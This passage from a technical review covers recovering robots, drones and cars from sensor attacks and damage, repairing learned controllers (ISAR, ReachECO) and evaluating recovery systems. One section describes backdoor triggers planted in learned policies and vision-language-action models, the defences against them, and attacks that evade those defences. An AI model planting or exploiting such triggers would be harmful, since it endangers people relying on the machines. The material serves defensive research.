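These tests changed the robot's surroundings and disturbed the robot, but they didn't damage it. Damage can also weaken the guard. In the earlier example x′ = x + u, the fallback u = −2x returns the state to zero. If the actuator delivers only half of each command, then x′ = x − x = 0, and the fallback only holds the state where it is. With any greater loss, the state moves away from zero despite the fallback. A guard for a damaged machine therefore has to account for the damage before the student starts to experiment. Otherwise, the student's inner limit may lie beyond the point where the teacher can still recover the machine.

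### Learning from false readings

An attacker who controls some of the readings can also influence what the controller learns. If false accelerometer data make a drone appear to respond weakly, an encoder may infer that a rotor is failing, and the policy will compensate for a fault that doesn't exist. Once the attack ends, the false data leave the encoder's window, which covers one second in Kim and colleagues' design, and z can return to normal. If the attack also changed the controller's weights, those changes remain.

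In the self-training ensemble, the risk depends on how many members the attacker corrupts and how confident those members remain. Suppose five equally confident members choose an action, the correct action is 0, and corrupted members propose 1.

| Corrupted members, in order of combination | Consensus with the ensemble's rule | Consensus with the standard Kalman rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 0.5 | 0.2 |
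| First three | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Last three | 0.875 | 0.6 |

Under the standard rule, a corrupted majority pulls the consensus more than halfway to the wrong answer. Under the ensemble's rule, the positions of the corrupted members matter more than how many there are, and a single corrupted member at the end has as much influence as the other four together. Reporting uncertainty helps only partly. If the last three members are corrupted and report nine times the variance of the healthy ones, the consensus is still 0.44, compared with 0.14 under the standard rule, where 0 is the correct answer and 1 is the corrupted members' answer.

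Training then spreads the error. If the last three members are corrupted and all five stay equally confident, every member moves towards 0.875. The two healthy members learn to respond to true readings with a wrong action, and they will keep responding that way after the attack stops, until further training corrects them.

An attacker may need only a few sensors to reach a majority of the ensemble's members. If each of five members receives each reading with a probability of one half, a single false reading reaches at least three members in 50% of possible ensembles. With two false readings, at least three members receive at least one of them in 90% of ensembles, and all five do in 24%. Giving each member fewer readings would lower these percentages but leave it with less information for ordinary control. A careful attacker would also choose plausible values, so that the corrupted members'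 confidence stays high.

Lemmel and colleagues didn't test against an attacker. They state that they haven't tested mixed corruption of several sensors at once, or disturbances that depend on the robot's actions, as a responsive attacker's would. The experiments with MAVEN and with the controllers from Kim and colleagues and from Gravina and colleagues involved physical changes but no deliberately falsified readings.

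A Simplex guard doesn't solve this problem if it receives the same false readings. If those readings make a tipping robot appear upright, Real-DRL's teacher stays inactive and the student trains as if its commands had worked well.

The system should therefore diagnose the problem before the controller learns from it. A weakened motor changes the machine's real motion, so healthy gyroscopes, accelerometers and cameras should all register the change, whereas a false reading from one sensor usually contradicts the others. While the cause is unclear, the system can let z adapt but keep the weights fixed, or train a copy of the controller that doesn't yet issue commands. It should also store the original weights. Restoring them would undo the effects of poisoned training, but if the machine is damaged, it would also erase what the controller had learned about handling the damage.

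## Repairing the learned controller before it returns to service

Restoring a controller's original weights helps only if those weights were sound. If a mistake left by training caused the emergency, the restored controller will probably fail again in similar conditions. Before the network returns to service, engineers have to find out whether it caused the emergency, correct it if so without breaking what already worked, and check the result.

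### Establishing that the network was at fault

A car that hits a queue of traffic may have a badly trained network, a false sensor reading or worn brakes. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, check whether different outputs from the network alone would have prevented the failure. They treat the network as a closed box, so the method also works on a component whose maker keeps its design secret. It has four steps:

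1. The software divides the possible inputs and outputs into small cells and turns the network into a table with one output cell for each input cell. It keeps halving the cells until the table reproduces the failure in a simulator.
2. It fills in the table at random and simulates the result, again and again, until one version prevents the failure.
3. It moves the outputs in this successful table back towards the network's own, one small step at a time. It keeps each step only if the simulated run still succeeds.
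4. It returns the entries that still differ. The network's outputs in those cells are the cause of the failure, and the new outputs are the repair.

Suppose a greatly simplified car network coasts when the queue is far away or at middle distance and brakes only when the queue is near, which is too late. A random table that brakes at all three distances prevents the crash. Changing "far" back to coasting doesn't bring the crash back, so the software keeps that change. Changing "middle" back to coasting causes the crash again, so the software undoes that change. The cause is therefore coasting at middle distance. This follows Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause as a minimal set of facts whose change would have changed the outcome.

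If the search finds a repair, the simulated run is certain to meet its requirement. If it finds none, the method offers a statistical statement instead. After

N = (1/p − 1)z²

failed random tables in a row, at most a share p of all tables would have prevented the failure. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96, so a limit of one table in 1,000 takes 3,838 failures.

This is weak evidence that the network is not at fault, because a good controller may exist even though random guessing never finds it. With 252 input cells and 20 output cells, there are about 10³²⁸ possible tables, and one in 1,000 of them is still about 10³²⁵ tables.

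The method also needs an accurate, deterministic simulator. Each table gets a single run, so if the simulator included random gusts, a table could succeed by luck and a failure caused by the wind would be wrongly attributed to the network. A simulator that models the brakes as perfect could also hide a fault in the real brakes.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the other. The car had to reach the top within 110 steps, and a small neural network failed to do this from a standing start. The search found three successful tables, and all three still worked after the software had moved them back towards the original. Simulation took nearly all the computing time. For one table, the third step took about two and a half hours, or 83 minutes with a faster search.

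The repair based on that table changed 153 of the 252 cells, too many for a precise diagnosis. At least 43 of those changes were unnecessary, because a run of 110 steps visits at most 110 cells and outputs in the other cells can't affect it. A likely reason is that the software tests the steps one at a time, while a later step can send the car along a new path that avoids cells it needed before.

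The repair also covers only one starting state. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the new table may fail from others.

### Repair with preservation

A repair that fixes one situation can easily break another, because the same weights determine the network's output in every situation. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a care robot that reaches a patient's bed in time from every room except the kitchen. Changing the weights to fix the kitchen route may make the robot fail from the living room. The paper's algorithm, ISAR, repairs as many failing starting states as it can while protecting those that already work.

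ISAR divides the starting states into small regions and runs a verifier on each. The verifier is sound but incomplete, so every starting state in a region that passes will succeed, but a region that doesn't pass may still be safe. ISAR also simulates 100 starting states in each region. It protects the regions that passed verification and tries to repair those with at least one simulated failure. It doesn't protect or repair the remaining regions, which didn't pass verification but had no simulated failures.

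The algorithm then searches for weights θ that maximise an energy function:

E(θ) = average of ρ over the failing starts + λ × average of log ρ over the protected starts

Here ρ is the robustness score of the run from each start, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much the protection term counts. The logarithm acts as a barrier because it falls steeply as a score approaches zero. Suppose a change in the weights raises the average score of the failing starts by 0.1 and lowers every protected score by 0.1. If the protected scores were 5, the protection term falls by only 0.02 and the energy rises. If they were 0.5, the term falls by 0.22 and the energy drops by 0.12.

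ISAR searches by simulated annealing. At each iteration it adds a little random noise to all the weights and computes the change in energy, Δ. It accepts any improvement. It also accepts some worse candidates, with probability

exp(Δ/τ)

so that the search can leave a dead end. (The paper prints −Δ, which is the form for minimising an energy.) The temperature τ starts at 1 and falls by 5% per iteration. A candidate with Δ = −0.12 has an 89% chance of acceptance at the start, 21% after 50 iterations and almost none after 100.

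The barrier discourages harm, but a large gain elsewhere can outweigh it. ISAR therefore also rejects any candidate that makes even one protected sample fail, whatever its energy. It starts with the failing regions closest to success and adds each one it repairs to the protected set. When the search ends, the verifier checks every region again, because success from 100 sampled starts doesn't prove that the whole region is safe.

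### What ISAR repaired

In the first experiment, a simulated underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The second used Mountain Car with 900 starting regions. The table compares ISAR with an unguarded version that had neither the barrier nor the safeguard.

| Task and method | Verified regions | No proof, no failure found | Failing regions | Failing regions repaired | Verified regions lost |
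|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | | |
| Underwater vehicle, unguarded | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 730 | 9 |
| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 730 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | | |
| Mountain Car, unguarded | 485 | 52 | 363 | 189 | 29 |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 123 | 0 |

For the underwater vehicle, protecting verified regions did not reduce the number of repairs, as ISAR and the unguarded version each repaired 730 regions. On Mountain Car, ISAR repaired 66 fewer regions than the unguarded version and left more regions failing overall, but it kept every verified one. The better result depends on where the machine usually starts. A third method, which followed the gradient of the energy, repaired nothing in either task because every step it tried made a protected start fail.

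"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "verified". It means that none of the 100 sampled starting points led to a failure, but ISAR also uses those samples to guide its search, so new samples might expose more failures. After the repair, the verifier could prove only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions safe. Those proofs assume negligible sensor noise, so they don't cover false sensor readings.

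The repair also did some damage in Mountain Car. Repairing 123 of 523 failing regions should have left 400, but the table lists 410. No verified region was lost, so ten of the 11 regions without a proof, which ISAR hadn't protected, must have started to fail.

These computations are far too slow for an emergency. For the underwater vehicle, verification took an average of 233 seconds per region, or about 130 processor-hours for all 2,000. On the researchers' 40 processors, one pass takes a little over three hours, and ISAR needs one pass before the repair and another after it. The search took seven rounds of about four minutes each. Mountain Car regions took 33 minutes each to verify, so a pass takes about 12 hours on 40 processors. Until this work is finished, a fallback controller must run the machine, or the machine must stay parked.

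### Local patches from failed safety checks

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed proof to guide the repair. Its method, ReachECO, computes which states the machine could reach under its controller and, if any are unsafe, works out which earlier commands have to change. ISAR doesn't use a failed proof this way because it calls the verifier only before and after its search.

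A controller may issue the dangerous command long before the violation. The car that needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second must brake fully by 45 metres from the queue to stay 5 metres away from it. If its controller runs at ten steps per second and brakes at 41 metres instead, it brakes only two steps late. But the car doesn't come within 5 metres of the queue until about 27 steps after it starts braking, and by then no command can prevent the violation.

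ReachECO handles this by searching backwards from the violation. At the step before it, ReachECO looks for a different command that keeps the machine safe for one step. If there is none, it goes back another step and looks for commands that keep the machine safe for two steps, and so on. When no available command can prevent a violation from a given state, ReachECO adds that state to a "losing set", which later searches treat as unsafe. For the braking car, a complete losing set would contain every state with too little room to stop, and the software could find the late braking directly instead of going back some 30 steps.

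Each successful search produces a constraint on the controller. These constraints can conflict, for example if one requires braking in a cell where another requires coasting. A solver looks for one command per cell that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then repeats the safety check from the first step the change could have affected.

The repaired controller is

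π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

where π is the original controller, Δ_q is the correction for cell q, and g_q(x) is 1 if the state x lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. Outside the patched cells the controller behaves exactly as before.

The method always stops and returns either a controller it has proved safe or the answer "unknown". The proof covers a fixed number of steps, or all future time if the set of reachable states stops growing. A safe controller may still exist when the answer is "unknown", because the calculation overestimates the states the machine could reach and may consider only some of the possible commands.

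In the main experiment, a simulated car followed another that drove at constant speed. The table gives averages over five trained controllers, except for the REASSURE patch, which the researchers applied to one network. Some methods received the full losing set in advance, and others received only the information that a collision was unsafe.

| Method | Known in advance | Time | States with a changed command | Proved safe |
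|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Losing set | 2 s | 8.2% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the same type of controller | Losing set | 25 s | 96.9% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning an ordinary neural network | Losing set | 1,760 s | 47.8% | Yes |
| Patching an ordinary network (REASSURE) | Losing set | 88 s | 1.2% | No |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only new command | Collision only | 19 s | 12.6% | Yes |
| Further reinforcement learning (STLGym) | Collision only | 47 s | 41.4% | No |

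ReachECO made all five controllers provably safe for all future time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning also led to a safety proof but changed far more of the controller's behaviour. Further reinforcement learning was unstable, and none of the resulting controllers avoided every collision in simulation. REASSURE changed the smallest share of commands, partly because the network was safer to begin with. Its patch was large, though, adding 2,350 parameters, while ReachECO added only a few hundred small lookup tables. The 88 seconds for REASSURE cover only the repair, not verification, because the verifier couldn't handle the structure of the patched network.

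ReachECO also repaired controllers for a docking task that ran for more than 850 steps. Each repair took 15 to 65 minutes. One controller had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the required starting area, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. In a third task, a car had to steer around two obstacles. Its controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs but failed the safety check. The simulations may have missed a rare danger, or the check may have been too cautious. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed.

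### Limits of ReachECO

ReachECO requires a controller that gives one fixed command throughout each cell of the state space, so it doesn't work on ordinary neural networks. Kresse and colleagues used networks that are trained in the usual way but then converted into a circuit of small lookup tables. An operator with a conventional network would first have to train a replacement of this kind.

Long searches take a lot of computation. When the following car could start up to 30 metres behind the other, repair took 163 seconds without a losing set, 29 seconds when the software built one during the repair, and 3 seconds with the exact set. When the gap could be up to 100 metres, the search had to go back at least 11 steps. With 11 candidate commands per step, there are about 285 billion possible sequences over 11 steps, so the researchers allowed only full braking.

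The simulated car could also brake at 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times what a real car can manage. A car with weaker brakes takes longer to stop, so mistakes lie further back in time and the search has to go deeper.

The number of cells is another obstacle. With ten intervals per variable, a system with two state variables has 100 cells, while a quadcopter with 12 has a trillion. ReachECO reduces the work by examining only the cells the machine can reach, but all three tasks had few state variables. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

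### Networks with hidden triggers

An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears, perhaps a three-by-three-pixel patch in the corner of an image or a particular sequence of moves by another machine. Reloading the stored weights doesn't remove the backdoor, because they contain it too.

Ordinary tests rarely expose it either. ISAR's 100 sampled starting states per region would miss a response that depends on one unusual combination of position and speed. A proof for the whole region would cover that combination, but not a trigger that arrives through a false sensor reading or one in a camera image that the model leaves out.

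*PolicyCleanse* (2022) is an early defence for learned policies that compete against each other. It looks for abnormal rewards and then trains the policy to unlearn its hidden response. BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) try to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the network. In *BehaviorGuard* (2026), Yu, Yin and colleagues compared BIRD and SHINE with plain retraining and a method of their own. The table gives average scores for the game Breakout and win rates for two simulated contests, first without the trigger and then with it.

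| Defence | Breakout, score | You Shall Not Pass, win rate | Cooperative task, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 / 33 | 48.7% / 18.3% | 99.1% / 21.9% |
| Retraining | 435 / 309 | 37.3% / 27.7% | 98.6% / 82.6% |
| BIRD | 478 / 404 | 44.1% / 43.6% | 93.5% / 95.1% |
| SHINE | 506 / 571 | 48.4% / 47.2% | 98.7% / 98.6% |
| BehaviorGuard | 465 / 518 | 51.0% / 47.8% | 98.5% / 96.9% |

Retraining without knowledge of the trigger removed only part of its effect, and in the game You Shall Not Pass it also made the policy worse at its normal task. BIRD and SHINE restored most or all of the lost performance. Breakout scores vary by more than 100 points from game to game, so small differences between them mean little.

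Both methods rely on unusual rewards to find the trigger, so they did worse when the attacker had kept the rewards looking normal during training. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, SHINE fell from 1.07 against ordinary triggers to 0.72 against these attacks, and BIRD fell from 0.88 to 0.64. SHINE took 6.75 hours and BIRD took 1.3 hours, compared with 35 minutes for BehaviorGuard. The developers of a competing method ran all of these tests.

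BehaviorGuard leaves the weights alone and corrects commands during operation. It records how likely the policy normally is to choose each action k, with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, and computes a drift score:

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

If a policy's braking probability normally averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sudden jump to 0.7 is five standard deviations above average and adds 12.5 to the score. After five high scores in a row, the software replaces the policy's action half the time with the action the policy usually takes at that point in a run.

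That replacement depends on the elapsed time and ignores the current state. This may work in a game that unfolds much the same way each time, but it could be dangerous in a car, where the usual command 12 seconds into a trip may not suit the traffic ahead. The method also needs records of clean behaviour, and Yu and colleagues leave to future work the problem of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small. BehaviorGuard is closer to a runtime guard than to a repair, since the backdoor stays in the network.

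For robots controlled by vision-language-action models, *TMT* (2026) proposes removing the backdoor with a copy of the model itself. A frozen copy, the teacher, chooses actions from clean images. The same actions run in two environments, one with the trigger and one without, which produces pairs of images from matching situations. A second copy, the student, then learns to minimise

‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(õ) − teacher(o)‖²

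where o is the clean image and õ the one with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour, and the second teaches the student to act as if the trigger weren't there. Nobody has to supply correct actions by hand. But the engineers need images that contain the trigger, so they have to discover it first, and a second trigger that they haven't found could survive.

### Patching, changing weights or retraining

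A patch is the most predictable repair, because everything outside the patched cells stays the same. It suits a controller with a few state variables and a few known failures. But its size grows with the number of failures, and it can't easily cover camera images, which have far too many possible inputs to divide into cells. The mistake also remains in the underlying network, so the failure returns if engineers reuse that network in another machine without the patch, as Lu and colleagues point out about output patches in general.

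Changing the weights adds no computation during operation, and one change can correct many situations at once, as it did for the underwater vehicle. But such repairs are risky because each change can affect every output, and the unguarded version of ISAR lost verified regions in both tasks.

Retraining is the least targeted of these methods. It makes sense when the network fails in many situations, or when the machine or its surroundings have changed so much that the old behaviour isn't worth preserving. The evidence that it repairs a specific fault is poor. Further training failed to make the car-following controller safe, and it left part of the backdoor's effect in place in the games and contests. A retrained network is in effect a new controller, and engineers should test it as one.

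### Verification after repair

Whatever the repair method, engineers have to check the whole controller, not just the part that failed. They also have to choose a repair that their verifier can analyze. The REASSURE patch changed the fewest commands in the car-following test, but without a proof, nobody knows whether it made the car safe.

A proof applies to the model of the machine, so a repair after physical damage needs an updated model.

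Other parts of the recovery system may depend on the old network too. The software sensors that Choi and colleagues built for drones predict the combined behaviour of vehicle and controller, so they would need refitting after a repair. Otherwise the repaired controller's normal behaviour could look like an attack. A safety monitor that learned to predict the machine's motion under the old network has the same problem.

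The verified regions can also serve as the target set for the next recovery, so that the repaired network takes over from a state covered by a proof. For the underwater vehicle, this set would consist of 173 small regions, so the recovery controller would have to steer quite precisely to reach one.

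## Testing a recovery system and comparing the evidence

A proof about a repaired controller covers only the controller. The detector, the estimator and the fallback can still fail, either individually or because they don't work together, so engineers have to test the whole system from the start of an attack to the end of the mission. Published tests measure different things, so their success rates are hard to compare.

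### What to measure

Two measures follow from the definition of recovery: the share of runs in which the system never leaves the safe set, and the share in which it reaches the target set by the deadline. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

Recovery time should be measured from the start of the attack. In the SpecGuard tests, Dash and colleagues measured it from detection, which leaves out the detection delay. Suppose one system detects an attack after 0.5 seconds and recovers 3 seconds later, while another detects it after 4 seconds and recovers 1 second later. The second system is three times as fast when timed from detection, but it takes 5 seconds from the start of the attack, compared with 3.5 for the first. The CySER seminar slides count a late recovery as a failure to recover.

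If a run leaves the safe set, both the depth and the length of the violation matter. For example, if a drone must stay above 25 metres, one flight might sink to 24.5 metres for 20 seconds and another to 15 metres for one second. Their robustness scores are −0.5 and −10, so the second flight ranks as worse, because the score measures only the worst moment. The first flight is worse when they are ranked by time spent below the limit.

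Failures also differ in severity. The 2025 version of *ARMOR* reports successes and crashes separately for each attacked sensor. Under gyroscope attacks, one comparison method succeeded in 32% of runs and crashed in 60%. ARMOR succeeded in 83% and failed without crashing in the other 17%.

A system can stay safe throughout and still fail to complete much of its mission. *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark for Silent-Watch Operation of Electrified Ground-Platform Power Architectures* (2026) simulates a vehicle that runs its equipment on stored power. In its main comparison, the attack lasts from minute 10 to minute 40.

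| Case | Endurance | Critical load supplied | Unsafe time | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 45.0 min | 100% | 0 s | – |
| Attack, no defence | 42.9 min | 95.2% | 0 s | No alarm |
| Attack, with defence | 45.0 min | 100% | 0 s | 5 s |

A test that recorded only unsafe time would find no difference between the three cases.

Engineers can also measure the harm from false alarms by running the system without an attack. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* reports a test in which a simulated drone flew in a wind of 15 kilometres per hour, which was enough to trigger the detectors. Unnecessary recoveries delayed missions by more than 10% on average with the comparison methods for diagnosis, and by about 1% with DeLorean, the paper's own method.

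The same work measured the load on four real vehicles. DeLorean added 5.5% to 9.2% to processor time and needed about half a megabyte of memory. Under attack, it also used 14.4% to 22% more battery power, mostly because the recovery manoeuvres and delays kept the motors running longer. The extra battery use may matter more than the extra processor time when a drone is near the end of its charge. If a controller has a fixed time step, its slowest computation matters more than its average one, because a single late command can cause a crash.

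The field has no agreed measure of how well a recovery method works, so Lu and colleagues suggest using a guaranteed upper limit on the system's distance from the safe set after recovery, or a probability when a learned method can't offer a guarantee.

### Two meanings of success

A SpecGuard recovery counted as successful if the vehicle ended within 5 metres of the final waypoint without crashing or stalling. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of attacks after which the drone reaches its target set. In its example, a false satellite signal makes the drone descend, and the target set is a range of safe heights. A drone that climbs back into this range and hovers there until its battery runs low meets this definition of success but not SpecGuard's.

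The DeLorean tests used a third version, with a limit of 10 metres from the destination. The table applies all three versions to 100 invented flights.

| Outcome | Flights | Within 5 m of destination | Within 10 m of destination | Back at a safe height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regains height, ends 3 m from destination | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regains height, then hovers there | 15 | No | No | Yes |
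| Stays too low, ends 3 m from destination | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stays too low, ends 8 m from destination | 8 | No | Yes | No |
| Crashes | 7 | No | No | No |
| **Success rate** | | **70%** | **78%** | **75%** |

Only 60 of the flights meet every requirement, and none of the three success rates reveals this.

DeLorean's failed missions on real vehicles ended an average of 15.6 metres from the target, so some of them would probably have counted as successes under a distance limit of 20 metres.

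A change in the definition of success doesn't explain every change in a success rate. DeLorean completed every mission in its original simulations with one type of sensor under attack. When Dash and colleagues tested it for SpecGuard, with one sensor under attack at a time, it completed about 46% of missions under obvious attacks. They required missions to end within 5 metres of the destination instead of 10, but 81% of the failures were collisions. Even if every other failed mission had ended between 5 and 10 metres from its destination, the old limit would have raised the success rate only to about 56%.

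A difference in controllers, as well as the obstacles in the new tests, may explain the drop. The DeLorean paper describes passing the reconstructed state to a dedicated recovery controller, but Dash and colleagues write that DeLorean relies on the vehicle's original controller. When they separately tested reconstruction with the original controller, the success rate was 45.8%, almost the same as the figure they give for DeLorean. If they ran DeLorean without its recovery controller, the comparison understates what the full system can do.

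### How many runs a claim needs

If a system fails in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
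| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that fails almost one time in ten could therefore still complete 30 runs without a failure. SpecGuard's real rover completed all 20 of its missions, so its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Only ten of those missions involved stealthy attacks, and for these alone the rate could be as high as 26%. The real drone completed 18 of 20, so its failure rate could be as high as 28%. Dash and colleagues explain that safety precautions for experiments in public places limited the number of flights. They also ran more than 18,000 missions in simulation, where the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the simulator.

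Comparing two methods usually takes even more runs. Under attacks on the satellite receiver, ARMOR succeeded in 87% of runs and an earlier adversarially trained method in 82%, with no crashes for either. Reliably distinguishing two such rates takes about 800 runs per method. DeLorean's false alarm test had 20 missions per method. Its 5% rate means one unnecessary recovery, compared with three or four for the other methods. If two methods had the same true rate, a split at least as uneven as one against four would occur about a third of the time.

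The formula also assumes that the runs are independent draws from the conditions of interest. A thousand control steps from one flight count as one run, and 300 flights with the same route, wind and attack provide little evidence about other routes. A learned controller may also behave differently if its network is retrained with a different random seed, so a claim about the training method, rather than one network, requires testing several trained networks.

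### Attackers who know the defence

Attackers choose their attacks, so random testing can underestimate how often a recovery system will fail. If a system fails in one out of every 1,000 combinations of position, speed and false reading, a test with 300 random runs has a 74% chance of missing the weakness. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, so the failure rate in actual attacks could be close to 100% even if the system passed every test run.

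The tests of DeLorean include three attacks by an opponent who knows that the system discards recent data after an alarm and relies on an earlier window. The opponent therefore tries to stay undetected for longer than one window, so that false readings get into the trusted data. In simulated flights:

- A random bias on all sensors caused deviations of up to 5 metres, but the detector caught it within the first window.
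- A slowly growing bias started at 10 seconds and went unnoticed until 25 seconds. It pushed the drone 3.28 metres off course and corrupted the stored data.
- An intermittent bias also got past the detector and caused a deviation of 2.1 metres.

The drone recovered in all three cases because the errors in the stored data were small. The results are encouraging, but the researchers designed the attacks by hand and describe only one experiment for each. A harder test would use a program to search thousands of bias patterns for the most damaging one.

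SpecGuard faced a learning attacker only during training. Dash and colleagues evaluated it against constant, rising and falling biases. A stricter test would freeze the finished controller and then train a new attacker against it. An attacker that learns alongside the controller spends much of its time exploiting weaknesses that later training removes, and it may never find the ones that remain.

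With camera images, attackers who knew the defences of learned policies could still defeat them, which is a reason for caution. A useful test would give the attacker the detector's thresholds and the recovery software, allow a stated number of attempts, and report the worst result as well as the average. It would also let the attacker try to set off false alarms.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main families of methods. "Reliable data" means the measurements a method needs to work, and the last column gives the kind of controller that needed recovery in the tests.

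| Method | Model of the system | Reliable data | Training data | Guarantee | Speed | Tested on | Controller being rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the true state among false sensors | Linear | More than half the sensors, and the right ones | None | Exact state, without noise | Exact search very slow, approximation fast | Mainly theory | Any, in principle |
| Software sensors | Fitted or learned | Readings from before the attack | Normal operation | None; errors grow | Within a control step | Real and simulated vehicles | Conventional |
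| Correcting images and observations | Usually none | Enough of the true signal | Clean data, often much of it | None against a capable attacker | One step, or a whole batch of images | Simulated robots, games, image sets | Learned, or image classifiers |
| Verified fallback | Accurate, at least within known limits | The true state | None | Safety, if the switch is early enough | One step, or the length of a reboot | Laboratory helicopter, simulations | Conventional or learned |
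| Planned manoeuvre | Accurate, linear or repeatedly linearised | A good starting state | None | Any plan found works within error limits | About 1–40 ms for small linear systems | Simulations | Conventional |
| Trained recovery controller | Usually a simulator | Healthy or reconstructed readings | Simulated attacks or recordings | Usually none | One network evaluation | Real and simulated vehicles | Mostly conventional |
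| Adaptation during operation | Usually a simulator | Honest readings | Simulated damage | None without a guard | Under a second to minutes | Real robots and drones | Mostly learned |
| Offline repair | Accurate simulator | Not used during repair | The network and its failures | Sometimes a proof within the model | Seconds to many hours | Simulations | Learned |

The families of recovery methods with the strongest guarantees need an accurate model and a reliable state, but a sensor attack makes the state unreliable. The families that researchers have tested most on real machines offer few guarantees. Real-DRL combined a learned policy, a physical robot and a safety proof, but its tests involved pushes and loads instead of attacks. No published experiment appears to combine a learned controller, a deliberate attack, a physical machine and a proof of recovery.

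### Which attacks researchers study

The survey by Lu and colleagues lists the part of the system that each recovery method assumes is under attack. Leaving out the two exploratory papers, the counts are:

| Part under attack | Shallow recovery | Deep recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Communication | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| No particular part | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Controllers or actuators specifically | 0 | 0 | 0 |

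The zeros slightly exaggerate the gap, because some of the 11 general methods handle hijacked controllers or faulty actuators. Examples include the designs that restart an attacked computer and the quadcopter policy that coped with a stuck motor. But a method presented as working for any cause may have been tested on only one or two. Only four of the 28 papers address a particular type of attack, two of them blocked communication and two attackers who switch targets.

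Around half of the papers assume linear dynamics, and many also assume that engineers know the equations. Four of the seven papers on estimating the state under sensor attack need a known model, as do seven of the ten deep methods discussed in the survey. Lu and colleagues add that methods with a known model usually guarantee recovery, while those without one usually don't.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has begun to fill the gaps, although much of it still focuses on sensors. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) changes how a conventional controller uses its sensors without changing the controller's normal behaviour. In a simulation of four connected water tanks with a false sensor reading, the redesign made one of the controller's two commands more robust to the attack and the other less robust. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control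 under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* handles nonlinear dynamics but covers only attacks on sensors.

Two other projects address attacks on actuators and software rather than sensors. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* covers actuators in systems with distinct states. Gecko, which Li, Wang and Zhang presented in *Software Availability Protection in Cyber-Physical Systems* at USENIX Security 2025, covers software. Defences commonly stop a program when they detect a violation, which is dangerous if the program is flying a drone. Gecko instead restores the program's execution in time for it to keep controlling the machine.

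For learned controllers, recent research on actuators mostly concerns faults, such as weak joints and damaged rotors, while research on attacks inside the network concerns hidden triggers. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey's count for papers after 2023, so it isn't clear whether the overall balance has shifted or there are just more exceptions.

### Shared tools and independent checks

A shared toolbox would let researchers run different methods on the same systems under the same attacks. In *CPSim*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no widely used toolbox of this kind for security problems. Existing simulators either were built for realism but left out attacks, or simulated attacks but not recovery.

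Their own toolbox, CPSim, is written in Python and publicly available. It simulates a controlled system step by step and can add a constant error to the sensor readings, delay them or replay old ones. It includes attack detectors, reachability analysis for estimating deadlines, and several recovery methods, including software sensors and the planning methods from the same group. Users can add their own systems, attacks and controllers, including learned ones. They can also replace the built-in simulator with AirSim for drones, CARLA for cars or a physical test rig. Zhang, Liu and Kong had demonstrated an earlier version with two recovery cases in *Simulation and Security Toolbox for Cyber-Physical Systems*.

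Two groups can both use CPSim and still get results that aren't comparable if they choose different starting states, attack sizes or definitions of success. A benchmark has to fix these choices in advance. The silent-watch benchmark does so for one vehicle's power system. Its designers wrote the model in both MATLAB and Simulink and compared the two versions on five scenarios. If the results change when they later connect real hardware, they can attribute the difference to the hardware and its communication delays rather than to a programming error. RoAd-RL offers a common test for attacks on reinforcement learning. No benchmark with fixed attacks, deadlines and scoring appears to cover physical recovery across drones, cars and plants.

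Independent replication is also scarce. Before comparing DeLorean with three earlier methods, its developers reproduced those methods' published results and then tested the methods on attacks against several sensors. PID-Piper completed 100% of simulated missions with one type of sensor under attack, 20% with two and none with three or more. The quadratic planning method's completion rate fell only from 90% to 82% as the number of sensor types under attack rose from one to five. These results help show where each method stops working, but PID-Piper came from the same laboratory as DeLorean, and the comparison was part of the case for the new method. Most other comparisons in the field were also made in support of a new method. The code for DeLorean and SpecGuard is public, so a group with no method of its own to promote could repeat the tests.

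### Evidence from the field

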